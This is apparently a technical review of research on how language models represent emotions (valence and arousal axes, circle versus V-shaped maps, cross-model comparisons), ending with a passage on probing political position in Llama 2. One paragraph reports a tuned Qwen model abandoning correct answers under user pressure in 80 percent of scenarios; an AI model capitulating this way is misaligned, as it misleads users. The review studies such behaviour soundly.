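Arousal is also less securely tied to a single component. Sofroniew and colleagues report that it occupies a mix of the second and third components, depending on the layer. PCA generally has this problem when two components capture similar amounts of variance, because small changes in the data can rotate them into each other. In Gemma 2 27B, the second and third components capture 13.4 and 11.6 percent of the variance. When Hollowell refitted the PCA on only the 45 rated words, arousal moved off the second component, although the vectors were the same. Whether the second component corresponds to arousal therefore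 depends on the word list as well as the model. A study can guard against this by reporting the correlations for the first several components and for more than one word list.

Sofroniew and colleagues do not find these results particularly surprising and treat them as a sanity check on the vectors. They expect that a simple text-embedding model, applied to their stories or even to the emotion words, might show similar structure. Hollowell's data support this for valence. Vectors built from Gemma's table of token vectors, before any layer has run, correlate with human valence at 0.48 but with arousal at only 0.18.

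### Axes fitted to ratings

Sun and colleagues let the arousal axis be a mixture of principal components. They applied PCA to the vectors for the 27 GoEmotions labels, then used ridge regression to predict each label's rating from its position on the components.

The team got the ratings by asking the model itself, in three different wordings, to rate each label for valence and arousal. In Llama 3.1-8B, the first component alone correlated with valence at r = 0.89, while no single component correlated with arousal above 0.54. The regression raised these correlations to 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family gave 0.96 and 0.97 for valence, and 0.79 and 0.81 for arousal.

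These correlations are measured on the same 27 labels used to fit the axes, so high values are easy to get. Without a penalty, a regression on k components explains an average of k/26 of the variance in random ratings. Ten components would explain 38 percent, a correlation of about 0.62, and 20 components would give a correlation of about 0.88. The penalty reduces this effect but does not remove it. The valence result is fairly safe because one component nearly suffices, but the arousal result depends much more on the regression. Leaving out one emotion at a time, refitting, and predicting the missing rating would give a fairer estimate.

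Sun and colleagues tested the axes on new material, 44,728 single English words with human ratings. The best correlations across layers were 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal, so the axes account for at most about 50 percent of the variance in valence ratings and 5 percent in arousal ratings. The team reports p-values below 10⁻¹⁶ for both correlations, but with so many words, a correlation of 0.04 would also pass that threshold.

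The drop may be due to overfitting, but Sun and colleagues favor the explanation that arousal depends on context that an isolated word lacks. The test can't distinguish between these explanations because it changed both the labels and the kind of text. Applying the axes to comments that express emotions left out of the fit would help distinguish them.

A further check suggests that the arousal axis is loosely determined. The team repeated the fit with human ratings in place of the model's own and compared the resulting axes. Across all layers of all three models, the cosine between the two valence axes stayed above 0.90, while the cosine between the two arousal axes stayed above only 0.65. A cosine of 0.65 is an angle of about 49 degrees, so two reasonable sets of ratings can give quite different directions for arousal.

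### How round is the circle?

When Sun and colleagues projected the 27 emotion vectors onto the fitted axes, the points seemed to form a ring. They measured this by fitting a circle and computing

circularity = mean distance from the center / standard deviation of those distances

A perfect ring has infinite circularity because all its points are the same distance from the center. The reported values are 4.08 for Llama 3.1-8B, 3.13 for Qwen3-8B and 2.76 for Qwen3-14B. These values mean little without comparison scores for shapes that are not rings.

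Take points spread evenly over a filled disc of radius R. The share of points at distance r from the center grows in proportion to r, which gives

mean distance = 2R/3

mean squared distance = R²/2

variance of the distance = R²/2 − 4R²/9 = R²/18

circularity = (2R/3)/(R/√18) = 2√2 ≈ 2.83

For a round Gaussian cloud, which is densest in the middle, the mean distance from the center is σ√(π/2) and the variance is σ²(2 − π/2), so its circularity is √(π/(4 − π)), or about 1.91.

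The value for Qwen3-14B is slightly below that of a filled disc, and the value for Qwen3-8B is slightly above it. For 27 points drawn from a disc, the standard error of the circularity is roughly 0.45, so neither value is distinguishable from a disc's. Fitting the center also raises the value expected from a disc, because the fitted center is one from which the distances vary little. The three values come from different layers (5, 6 and 24), and if the team picked the roundest layer in each model, that would raise them too. Only Llama's 4.08 is clearly above the disc value. All three exceed the Gaussian value, so the points are at least not concentrated in the middle.

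Even a high score does not establish a ring, because circularity ignores the direction in which each point lies. Two tight groups on opposite sides of an empty space would score extremely high, since every point is about equally far from the midpoint. Llama's ratings of the 27 labels come close to this pattern. Thirteen labels have a valence of 0.50 or more, and the other fourteen have −0.30 or less. Only disappointment and sadness have arousal below zero. A circle fitted to these published ratings by the same method has a circularity of about 5.7, higher than for the vectors of any of the three models. Yet no labels lie along an arc of about 120 degrees between sadness and relief.

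Because Sun and colleagues chose the axes to reproduce these ratings, the projected vectors will tend to have the same layout. They acknowledge part of this problem, writing that the regression aligns the axes with ratings of words but does not strictly guarantee a circle among vectors extracted from text. A better test would report the largest empty arc along with the circularity, and would include calm, bored and tired, which have no labels in GoEmotions.

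### A V-shaped map built from classifiers

Choi and Weber's *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) used the same Reddit comments and described a V-shaped emotion space. They studied Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, an open model from Mistral AI. They asked each model to choose a comment's emotion from a shuffled list and mapped only the activations for correct answers, which were 19.4 percent of Gemma's answers and 13.7 percent of Mistral's. Twenty emotions had at least 100 correct answers in Gemma, and sixteen did in Mistral.

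For each pair of emotions, Choi and Weber trained a logistic regression to tell the two apart. They used its accuracy on held-out comments as the distance between the two emotions, reasoning that emotions with overlapping activations are harder to separate. Using only correct answers probably makes the emotions look more distinct than they are, since it leaves out many ambiguous comments.

Classical multidimensional scaling (MDS) then turns the table of distances into a map. It squares every distance and computes

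B = −½ J D² J

where D² is the table of squared distances and J is a matrix that subtracts row and column averages. The eigenvectors of B with the largest eigenvalues supply the coordinates. If the table holds exact straight-line distances, MDS recovers the original points up to rotation and reflection. In nearly all layers of Gemma, and in all but the early layers of Mistral, the two-dimensional map had neutral at the point of a V, with pleasant emotions along one arm and unpleasant emotions along the other.

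To compare the maps with human ratings, Choi and Weber used Procrustes alignment, which rotates (or reflects) and uniformly rescales one set of points to fit another as closely as possible:

R² = 1 − ‖aXR − Y‖² / ‖Y‖²

Here X is the model's map, Y is the human valence and arousal ratings, R is the rotation and a is the scale. Even unrelated maps align to some degree, so the researchers shuffled the emotion labels 2,000 times and realigned the maps each time. The p-value is the proportion of alignments at least as good as the real one. It was below 0.05 in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32, including Mistral's last 14. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a much larger model, it was below 0.05 in 34 of 80 layers.

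In Gemma, 36 of 42 layers passed the test, whereas about two would pass by chance. The result is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, although neighboring layers are too similar to count as 36 separate confirmations. But the test shows only whether the map fits the ratings better than a shuffled map does. A map that ordered emotions by valence and placed them at random on the other axis could pass, and so could a map shaped like a circle or a V.

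### A straight line can look like a V

Using classification accuracy as the distance between emotions can bend a straight line on the map, because accuracy cannot exceed 1. Suppose that grief, neutral and joy lie on a straight line, with neutral halfway. A classifier might separate neutral from each of the others with 90 percent accuracy. Grief and joy are twice as far apart, but the accuracy cannot double, so suppose it is 98 percent. Distances of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.98 form a triangle, so MDS places neutral about 0.75 away from the line between grief and joy, producing a V with an angle of 66 degrees.

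Statisticians call this bending a horseshoe. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (Diaconis, Goel and Holmes, 2008) analyzes it using the 2005 votes of 401 members of the US House of Representatives. The paper defines the distance d between two members as roughly the share of 669 roll calls on which they disagreed. It then applies MDS to 1 − exp(−d), which leaves short distances almost unchanged but compresses long ones. The result is two horseshoes, one for each party. The paper also shows mathematically that members spaced evenly along a single left-right line will form such a curve when only the distances between near neighbors are accurate.

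The ceiling is a concern in Gemma, where average accuracy exceeded 0.9 at every layer. Choi and Weber repeated the mapping with cosine distances between average activations, which do not have this ceiling, and again found clear groups of related emotions and significant alignment with human ratings. The ceiling therefore probably did not cause the alignment, but it may still have caused the V.

Comparing sadness with anger could help separate the two explanations. If the V reflects arousal, anger should lie well above sadness, because both are unpleasant but anger is higher in arousal. If it is an artificial horseshoe, height depends only on an emotion's distance from the middle of the valence ordering, so the two should lie at similar heights. Choi and Weber describe sadness, anger and disgust as grouped in the same corner of the map, even though Llama rated sadness lowest in arousal of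 all 27 labels in the study by Sun and colleagues. This suggests an artifact but does not prove it. Regressing each emotion's height on both its arousal and the absolute value of its valence would test the two explanations directly.

Choi and Weber also tested for curvature with Isomap, which can straighten a bent curve. It links each emotion to its nearest neighbors, measures the distance between any two emotions along these links, and applies MDS to those distances. They scored the maps by trustworthiness, a number from 0 to 1 that is higher when neighbors on the map are also neighbors in the original data. Isomap made little difference in maps of two or more dimensions, but on a one-dimensional map it raised the median score by 0.161 in Gemma and 0.127 in Mistral. Choi and Weber plausibly attribute this to Isomap unrolling the V into a line, but Isomap would also unroll an artificial horseshoe,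 because it relies on the short distances that the ceiling distorts least.

The curvature was modest. In Gemma, most distances along the links were between 1.00 and 1.80 times the straight-line distances, and in Mistral between 0.80 and 1.42. Choi and Weber conclude that the space is almost Euclidean and that linear methods remain a reasonable approximation. Because no path can be shorter than a straight line, the ratios below 1 mean that classifier accuracies are not exact distances.

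A similar V appeared in recordings of brain activity from 123 people watching emotional video clips. The distances were again classifier accuracies, so this result does not rule out the artifact.

### Human data on the V

A V might still be the right pattern to expect from a model trained on text, given the boomerang in people's ratings of words. In the Polish *Nencki Affective Word List (NAWL)*, arousal follows the curve

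arousal = 0.25 × valence² − 0.05 × valence + 2.03

which accounts for 48 percent of the variance. The researchers cite similar boomerangs in many other languages.

People's reports of their own feelings are less regular. *The Relation Between Valence and Arousal in Subjective Experience Varies With Personality and Culture* (Kuppens, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2017) describes a V on average, but with large differences between individuals. *On the Relationship Between Valence and Arousal in Samples Across the Globe* (2022) asked 8,590 people in 33 societies about a remembered moment. Arousal rose with pleasant feelings but not with unpleasant ones, which supports neither a symmetric V nor independence between the two dimensions. The share of variance in arousal explained by valence ranged from 5 percent in Finland to 43 percent in Beijing. So a V in a language model would match how people rate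 words better than how they report their own feelings.

The choice of emotions may explain much of the disagreement between the circle and the V. GoEmotions has few calm emotions. Relief, the calmest of its pleasant labels by Llama's ratings, had too few correct answers to appear in Choi and Weber's map for either Gemma or Mistral. Neither study could therefore check whether pleasant, calm emotions lie on the rim of a circle or near neutral. The studies also treat neutral differently. Sun and colleagues subtract it from every vector and do not plot it, while Choi and Weber plot it as a point. Two groups of emotions with a gap between them can resemble a circle, and adding neutral below them makes the same plot look like a V.

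*The Shape of Stories Inside Neural Networks*, by Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, also describes emotions as lying on a curved structure. Its example has only six emotions, too few to distinguish these shapes.

The list of 171 words is more informative, because it includes "serene", "nostalgic" and "depressed". Hollowell found emotions in all four corners of the plane formed by the first two components in Gemma 2 27B. "Loving", "compassionate" and "hopeful" were in the pleasant, low-arousal corner, and "depressed" and "sullen" were in the unpleasant, low-arousal corner. This counts against a strict V but does not establish a circle, which would also need an empty middle.

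### More than two dimensions

All these maps flatten the emotion vectors onto a plane, and much of their variation lies outside it. The participation ratio estimates how many dimensions share the variance:

participation ratio = (Σλₖ)² / Σλₖ²

Here λₖ is the variance along component k. The ratio is 3 if three components share the variance equally and the rest have none, and it is at most 2 if all the variance lies in a plane.

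The shares that Sofroniew and colleagues report bound the ratio for Claude. The first two components capture 26 and 15 percent, so no later one can capture more than 15. If the remaining 59 percent is spread very thinly, the ratio approaches 1/(0.26² + 0.15²), or about 11. If it is as concentrated as possible, the ratio is about 5.6. Either way, a plane of valence and arousal doesn't fully describe the space, so two emotions can have almost the same position in the plane and still differ in the other dimensions.

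Choi and Weber reported a ratio near 17 for Gemma-2-9B, close to the maximum of 19 for 20 emotions, and concluded that the space is diffuse rather than two-dimensional. They also compared the gaps between successive eigenvalues with those in shuffled tables of distances. The gap after the first eigenvalue was larger than expected in 16 of 42 layers, which fits one prominent axis, probably valence. They found no definite number of dimensions beyond that axis.

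Their method probably inflates the figure of 17. If a classifier could separate every pair of emotions equally well, all the distances would be equal and the ratio would be exactly 19, however the emotions were really arranged. Most accuracies are close to 100 percent, so the table of distances is close to that case. Sampling error also adds spurious dimensions. The smallest class in Gemma had 101 correct comments, which leaves about 40 test comments for a pair that includes it. At 90 percent accuracy, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, half the gap between 90 and 100 percent. *Confidence Sets for Multidimensional Scaling* (2025) notes that researchers often interpret the points on such maps without allowing for sampling error. Resampling the comments and repeating the whole procedure would show how much each emotion's position varies.

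Emotion vectors from the same size of Gemma give a lower estimate. In *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, Hollowell (2026) computed participation ratios for the 171 vectors in six Gemma 2 models and got values from 6.9 to 8.4, with 7.3 for the 9B base model. Estimating the dimension from each vector's distances to its two nearest neighbors gave about 4.3 in every model. This second estimate is lower because it measures local dimension, and a curved sheet can be nearly flat up close while extending into many dimensions overall. Hollowell did not compute uncertainties for either measure.

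The abstract of *Emotions Where Art Thou* refers to a "low-dimensional emotional manifold". These estimates of four to eight dimensions are compatible with that description, since an activation has thousands of dimensions, but they are well above the two dimensions of the circumplex.

### The cost of training in a circle

Yamauchi and Aizawa (2026), in *Are Emotions Arranged in a Circle?*, took the reverse approach. They trained models to place emotions on a circle and measured the effect on how well the emotions could be told apart. They spaced 12 emotions evenly around the circle and added one trainable transformer block to each of several pretrained models. One training objective pushed all texts with different emotions apart equally. Another, which they call CircularCSE, made the cosine between two texts match the angle between their emotions:

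loss = (cosine between texts i and j − cos Δθ)²

where Δθ is the angle between the two emotions on the circle. Texts with the same emotion had some extra leeway.

They then clustered new texts and scored the result with V-measure, which is 1 when the clusters match the emotion labels exactly. They also computed the correlation between the models' distances and distances on the circle. These are the averages over four datasets for two text-embedding models and one ordinary language model, all with a standard transformer block:

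| Model | Training | V-measure | Correlation with circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| mE5 | none | 0.342 | 0.574 |
| mE5 | equal separation | 0.760 | 0.317 |
| mE5 | circle | 0.717 | 0.757 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | none | 0.495 | 0.522 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | equal separation | 0.756 | 0.305 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | circle | 0.643 | 0.747 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | none | 0.094 | 0.217 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | equal separation | 0.725 | 0.358 |
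| Llama-3.2-3B | circle | 0.579 | 0.728 |

Training the embeddings to form a circle made the distances more circular but the emotions harder to separate, slightly in mE5 and more so in Llama. This is because neighboring emotions are 30 degrees apart when twelve are spaced evenly on a ring, while in a space with enough dimensions all twelve can be about 90 degrees apart. With 171 emotions on one ring, neighbors would be only about 2 degrees apart. The circle still worked well when the researchers reduced the embeddings to a few dimensions or used few labels.

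Training a model to predict text does not favor confining emotions to a ring, and a ring would blur distinctions that matter for choosing the right word. The untrained rows partially agree with the circle, particularly in the embedding models. But the measure of distance on the circle adds a fixed amount whenever one emotion is pleasant and the other unpleasant, so a model that only separated pleasant from unpleasant emotions would also show a positive correlation.

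## Repeating the emotion measurements in other models

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main axes of the emotion vectors line up with human ratings of valence and arousal. Studying one model isn't enough to explain why. The arrangement could be peculiar to Claude, or it could come from post-training, when developers turn a text predictor into an assistant and reward some tones of reply over others. It could also arise in any network that learns to predict human writing. Finding the same arrangement in other companies' models would rule out the first explanation, and finding it in a base model, which predicts text but has had no assistant training, would rule out the second. The third is harder to establish because the texts researchers feed to a model have emotional regularities of their own, which may produce some of the measured geometry.

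### Comparing models that have different axes

Researchers compare emotion vectors across models using representational similarity analysis. They compute a table of cosines between every pair of emotions within each model, then correlate the two models' tables. They can't take the cosine between a vector from Claude and one from Gemma directly, because the two vectors usually have different numbers of entries, and even when the numbers match, the entries do not correspond.

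Suppose model A has two numbers per activation and model B has three:

| | Joy | Excitement | Grief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | (3, 4) | (4, 3) | (−4, 3) |
| Model B | (1, 2, 2) | (2, 1, 2) | (−2, 2, −1) |

Every vector in A has length 5 and every vector in B has length 3, which gives these cosines:

| Pair | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Joy and excitement | 24/25 = 0.96 | 8/9 = 0.89 |
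| Joy and grief | 0 | 0 |
| Excitement and grief | −7/25 = −0.28 | −4/9 = −0.44 |

The two columns have a Pearson correlation of 0.99 and a rank correlation of 1. With only three pairs, a perfect rank match would happen by chance one time in six. More emotions give more pairs, with 210 for 21 emotions and 14,535 for 171. Because each emotion appears in many pairs, a significance test should shuffle the emotion names rather than treat every pair as an independent observation.

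A similar arrangement does not show that the vectors point the same way, as with the speaker and listener vectors in Claude. Sofroniew and colleagues and Hollowell also take the cosine between two tables without first subtracting each table's average, which can overstate how well the tables agree. For example, a table with entries 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and one with entries 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 have a cosine of 0.98, although the order is reversed. This mainly matters when all the entries are large and positive. Subtracting the mean over emotions spreads the entries around zero, and when Hollowell compared layers of Gemma with and without subtracting the table averages, the results differed by at most 0.00004.

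### The same 171 words without assistant training

Hollowell's replication is the most direct test of whether the geometry depends on assistant training. It applies the method used on Claude, including the same 171 words, to the base version of Gemma 2 27B, at layer 31 of 46. The first principal component captured 26.7 percent of the variance, against about 27 percent in Claude. It correlated with human valence ratings at 0.72 (0.81 in Claude), and the second component correlated with arousal ratings at 0.67 (0.66 in Claude). Resampling the 45 rated words gave intervals of 0.54 to 0.85 for valence and 0.48 to 0.80 for arousal. Each interval contains Claude's value, so these correlations can't distinguish the two models. Gemma's ten k-means groups also matched Claude's published groups about as well as Gemma's groupings from different random starts matched one another.

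So neither Claude's training nor assistant training in general is necessary for this geometry. However, the stories again came from Claude, so Hollowell also tested human-written and other outside text, checking whether vectors with a high cosine gave readings that rose and fell together. Across all pairs of emotions, the cosine and the correlation between readings were themselves correlated at 0.91. This is weaker support than it looks, because two vectors that point in nearly the same direction will give similar readings on almost any text. If activations varied equally in all directions, the correlation between the readings would equal the cosine.

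Other controls suggest that much of the geometry is available from the words alone. Hollowell built emotion vectors from Gemma's token embedding table, before any layer had run. The cosines between these vectors had an agreement of 0.88 with the cosines at layer 31.

Hollowell's follow-up compares nine pairs of models drawn from the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 at 2B, 9B and 27B. The paired models' tables agree at 0.992 to 0.996. Resampling the stories for a single model usually gives at least 0.998, so the models do differ, but only slightly. Hollowell also mapped the 2B base model's vectors into the 27B base model's space with a rotation and an overall scale, fitting each map on four-fifths of the emotions and testing it on the rest. All 171 emotions landed nearest their own vector. But word counts from the stories, with no language model, matched emotions across two separate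 sets of story topics about 88 percent of the time. Stories about fear share a vocabulary whatever their topic, and the vectors of any model that processes them will reflect some of that similarity. A study that gives the same texts to several models should therefore report a word-count baseline next to its correlations.

### How a word list can produce a finding

In base Gemma, 93 of the 171 emotions fall on the unpleasant side of the first component. This surplus of unpleasant emotions comes from the Claude team's choice of words, and Gemma if anything reduces it. Hollowell tested this with human valence ratings for 161 of the words. If each word's position depended only on its rating, 101 of them would fall on the unpleasant side, but only 88 did.

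PCA puts zero at the average of the listed words, not at a neutral feeling, so the number of words on each side depends on which words are listed. For example, if two pleasant words are at +3 and three unpleasant ones are at −2, the average is zero and three of the five words are on the negative side. Adding another pleasant word at +3 moves the average to 0.5, which leaves three words on each side even though the representation of the original five has not changed.

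Hollowell also regressed the positions on the ratings and found that the residuals did not tend to be negative. This test adds little because the residuals of an ordinary regression average zero whatever the data. It could only have detected a skew in their distribution.

The word list may also explain why Sun and colleagues found no single component for arousal among their 27 emotions. When Hollowell refitted Gemma's PCA on random sets of 27 words, arousal was no longer on the second component in about two-thirds of the sets, and the median correlation fell to 0.43. This suggests that the number of words matters, but which words are on the list and who rated them may matter as much. In the six-model comparison, arousal was on the second component in five models with 161 words rated in one lexicon, but in only two with 126 words from another.

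A more robust measure is how well the second and third components together predict arousal. In base Gemma 2 27B at layer 31, this is 0.75, compared with 0.67 for the second component alone.

### Small models from several developers

All the Gemma 2 models share training data and a tokenizer, so their agreement could be specific to that family. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) compared twelve models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, with a base and an instruction-tuned version from each of six families. Every model processed the same short passages for 21 categories, including neutral. Jeong recorded the last token's activation and used the layer where the emotion vectors were least alike, which was 25 to 58 percent of the way through, depending on the model.

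For five of the families (Qwen 2.5, SmolLM2, Llama 3.2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral), the rank correlations between tuned models' tables ranged from 0.74 to 0.92, with a mean of 0.83, and were highest between the two Llama generations. Base and tuned versions of the same model correlated at 0.92 to 0.99. This is good evidence that the arrangement is not specific to one developer's models, though all the models processed identical passages and there was no word-count baseline.

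Models with similar emotion geometry can behave differently. The emotion tables of the tuned Qwen and tuned Llama 3.2 models correlated at 0.81, close to the average for the group. But when a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the Qwen model abandoned its correct answer in 80 percent of scenarios and the Llama model in 20 percent.

Gemma-3 1B was the exception. The base version's table correlated at only 0.17 to 0.25 with those of the other eleven models, and at only 0.19 with that of its own tuned version. Jeong proposes that this model's emotion geometry is immature and that post-training organizes it, while leaving mature geometries unchanged. The measurements are questionable, though. Unrelated neutral sentences had an average cosine of 0.997 in this model, so nearly all activations pointed the same way and the emotion vectors were small differences between them. Its activations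 also became invalid numbers after about layer 12. Jeong used 16-bit floating point (fp16), which cannot hold a number above 65,504. Hollowell also got invalid values from fp16 in Gemma 2 27B, and switched to bfloat16, a format of the same size with a much wider range. Jeong's chosen layer came before the failure and may be sound, but repeating the extraction in bfloat16 would be an easy way to check. Rescaling the table would not help because, as Jeong points out, subtracting a constant from every entry or dividing every entry by a constant leaves both Pearson and rank correlations unchanged.

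The spread of cosines also weakens the case for maturation. Jeong describes a wide spread as a sign that a model distinguishes emotions well, but the spread is 0.33 in the supposedly immature model and about 0.10 in the larger ones.

### Precision and extraction method

Jeong also asked why studies of the same model disagree. For Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, Jeong compared vectors from existing passages with vectors from stories the model generated, and compared fp16 with INT8, a compressed format that stores values as 8-bit integers.

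| What changed | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Passages or generated stories, both fp16 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Details of the generation procedure | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| fp16 or INT8, both generated | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Passages in fp16, generated stories in INT8 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

The entries are rank correlations between tables. The second row is alarming because both sets of vectors came from what most researchers would call the same method. They differed in eight details, including the prompt, the token position, the layer and the baseline. Jeong's text and figure give different precisions for one side of this comparison. Only the figure's version, fp16 on both sides, fits the numbers.

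Sampling noise could explain much of the table. In the second row, one side of the comparison used one sample and the other used ten. Those ten should include repeats, because the procedure always picked the most probable next token and so should produce the same story whenever a prompt is repeated. Five prompts would therefore give about five distinct stories per emotion. For Mistral, changing both the method and the precision unexpectedly left agreement higher (0.41) than changing either alone (0.09 and 0.22). Both low values involve the fp16 generated stories, which suggests that this set of vectors was unreliable. Extracting each set twice from fresh stories would show how much agreement to expect when the method and precision stay the same.

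The INT8 comparison also probably used different texts for the two formats, because a small rounding error can change one word of a generated story and everything after it. The result would then reflect both the change in text and the direct effect of rounding on the vectors. Hollowell held the text fixed when comparing bfloat16 with 32-bit precision and found an average cosine above 0.9999 between corresponding vectors. INT8 is much coarser than bfloat16, so this does not show that INT8 rounding has little effect. Running both formats on the same stories would measure that effect.

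### Human-written text in several languages

*Emotions Where Art Thou* addresses the reliance on generated text by comparing directions from synthetic sentences with directions from eight datasets of human-written text, including tweets, news headlines, German plays and Hindi short stories. The datasets cover six languages (English, Spanish, German, Hindi, Italian and French), although the number given in the abstract is five. The models are Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 and Ministral.

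The average cosine between the real and synthetic versions of an emotion was between 0.83 and 0.94, and language made little difference. In base Llama, the average was 0.84 for both the English and the non-English datasets. These cosines are hard to interpret without a comparison with mismatched emotions, such as real anger with synthetic joy, because averages over any two sets of text can have a high cosine. The results from probes, which are classifiers trained on activations within the synthetic emotion space, are easier to interpret. The probes identified the emotions in human-written text with 39 to 47 percent accuracy, which is above chance but far from reliable.

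The distances between emotions carried over less well than the directions. In tuned OLMo 2, about half the layers severely stretched or compressed the distances. The paper therefore limits its claim of a universal emotional subspace to directions.

It also labels the components differently from the Claude study, calling the first valence, the second dominance and the fourth arousal. The labels are based on the order of a few emotions along each axis. The second axis runs from fear and sadness to happiness and surprise, which would fit valence about as well as dominance.

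### What post-training changes

Post-training could still change how active each emotion is, even if the geometry is mostly in place beforehand. Sofroniew and colleagues applied the same emotion vectors to the base and post-trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, measuring activations at the colon just before the reply. The two versions' activations correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally challenging ones. Post-training increased the activation of "brooding", "reflective", "vulnerable", "gloomy" and "sad", and decreased that of "playful", "exuberant", "spiteful", "enthusiastic" and "obstinate". The changes on neutral and challenging prompts correlated at 0.90, so post-training shifted the model toward lower valence and arousal in general, not only in difficult conversations.

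The replies changed in the same direction. When asked how it felt about being withdrawn from service, the base version answered that it would accept the decision, while the post-trained version's reply included "there's something unsettling about obsolescence". The team suggests training pushed the assistant away from both flattering enthusiasm and defensive hostility.

The comparison assumes that each vector means the same thing in both versions. Hollowell's Gemma 2 results make this plausible because the base and tuned tables agree above 0.99 at every size. But the tables would also match if tuning had rotated all the vectors together. A tuned model starts from its base model's weights, so the two share a coordinate system. Measuring the cosine between each emotion's base and tuned vectors would therefore test the assumption directly.

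Tuning had small effects on Gemma's geometry. Averaged over the three sizes, the valence correlation rose by 0.06 and the arousal correlation fell by 0.08. Both changes were smaller than the 0.15 threshold Hollowell had set in advance, but each was in the same direction at every size. At every size, "regretful" and "guilty" were also among the six emotions that moved furthest in the plane of the first two components.

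Post-training did not give Gemma the gloomier profile it gave Claude. On neutral dialogues, tuning the 27B model lowered "nostalgic", "guilty" and "reflective", and raised "resigned", "docile" and "anxious". "Reflective" had risen in Claude. Hollowell found at most a weak relation between the two models' shifts, although the prompts and token positions also differed. Post-training probably has no single emotional effect, as one would expect if developers train their assistants to have different manners.

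*Whether, Not Which* (2026) is compatible with Hollowell's results, although it seems to show larger effects from instruction tuning. It uses the silhouette score, which is 1 when texts with the same emotion form tight, well-separated groups and near 0 when the groups overlap. Instruction tuning raised the score from 0.044 to 0.091 in an 8B Llama model and lowered it from 0.089 to 0.038 in a 9B Gemma model, but all four values are close to zero. The score also measures how much individual texts scatter, while Hollowell's tables compare averages over 1,200 stories, which can keep their arrangement even if the individual texts spread out.

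### Arousal, depth and scale

Wherever these studies apply PCA to emotion vectors, the first component correlates with valence in at least some layers, but their other findings differ. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* shows the differences most clearly. It tests the instruction-tuned models Apertus-8B, whose training data are public, and Gemma-4-E4B from Google. Each model wrote its own set of stories for the 171 emotions, and the researchers ran both models on both sets.

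| Model | Author of the stories | Valence r (layer) | Arousal r (layer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B base | Claude | 0.71 (17 of 26) | 0.50 (17) |
| Gemma 2 27B base | Claude | 0.72 (31 of 46) | 0.67 (31) |
| Apertus-8B | Apertus | 0.72 (23 of 32) | 0.17 (18) |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma-4 | 0.76 (31 of 32) | 0.45 (26) |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus | 0.79 (13 of 42) | 0.21 (40) |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4 | 0.83 (16 of 42) | 0.41 (31) |

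The Gemma 2 rows use a layer fixed in advance and ratings of 45 words. The other four rows give the best layer for each correlation and use a different lexicon, so small differences between the two groups mean little. Within those four rows, switching to stories written by Gemma-4 hardly changes the valence correlation but raises the arousal correlation by a factor of about two or more in both models, perhaps because those stories vary more in intensity. A weak arousal axis can therefore come from the texts, and researchers should try a second corpus before attributing it to the model.

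The models also differ in how the correlations with valence and arousal change with depth. In Apertus, the first component's correlation with valence is almost zero until the middle of the network, then passes 0.6 by layer 21. In Gemma-4, measured on Apertus's stories, this correlation peaks early and is close to zero by layer 18. Measuring only at two-thirds depth, as in the Claude study, would have suggested that Gemma-4 has no valence axis. The overall arrangement of the emotions changed little across those layers, so valence had probably moved to other components. In base Gemma 2 27B, valence is present throughout and strengthens after the middle. The arousal correlation changes sign several times before settling at layer 27.

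In the Gemma 2 base models, the first component's share of the variance falls from 31.6 percent at 2B to 26.7 percent at 27B, while its correlation with valence stays at about 0.7. Hollowell had predicted that the share would rise. The larger models spread emotion over more directions, but a simple classifier identified the emotion of held-out stories about equally well at every size. The models differ in training as well as size, because Google trained the two smaller ones to imitate a larger model and trained the 27B model from scratch.

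The arousal correlation also rises with size in the base models, from 0.50 to 0.67, but nearly all of this apparent growth depends on the choice of layer in the 2B model. Two-thirds of that model's 26 layers is 17.33, which Hollowell rounded to 17. At layer 18, the correlation is 0.66.

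## Fitting a probe for left-right position

Emotions are usually labeled by category, so researchers usually build emotion vectors by subtracting average activations. Political position can also be measured as a number, such as a legislator's DW-NOMINATE score, and a regression can find the direction along which a model's activations rise with that score. Kim and colleagues did this for the members of one Congress, and anyone can repeat their procedure on an open model. Other studies start from labeled statements instead of named politicians, or subtract averages instead of fitting a regression, and each of these choices changes the resulting direction.

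### From a name to an activation

The team chose the 116th Congress, which sat from 2019 to 2021, because Llama 2's pretraining data run until September 2022. The list has 552 people: 449 from the House (including non-voting delegates and replacements), 102 from the Senate, and the president. The researchers prompted the model for a statement by each person, described as "a politician in the United States", and supplied the start of the reply, "In 2019, [name] said that". They recorded the output of every attention head before the model had written any of the statement.

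Only the politician's name changes between prompts, so any difference between two activations must come from the name or from what the model associates with it. The procedure uses nothing the politicians wrote or said.

### One regression per attention head

Kim and colleagues fitted a separate probe to each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-2-7b-chat. They used ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, and minimized

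L(θ) = Σᵢ (yᵢ − θ · xᵢ)² + λ‖θ‖²

Here i indexes the lawmakers in the training data, yᵢ is lawmaker i's score on the first dimension of DW-NOMINATE, and xᵢ is the head's output for the prompt with that lawmaker's name. The vector θ holds one weight for each of the output's 128 numbers, θ · xᵢ is the predicted score, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The fitted θ is the head's political direction.

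To test the probes, the team split the lawmakers at random into two halves of 276. They fitted each probe on one half, predicted the scores of the other half, and then swapped the halves. They measured success by Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the predictions with the order of the true scores:

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between lawmaker i's two ranks and n is the number of lawmakers in the test half. The reported figure is the average over the two halves.

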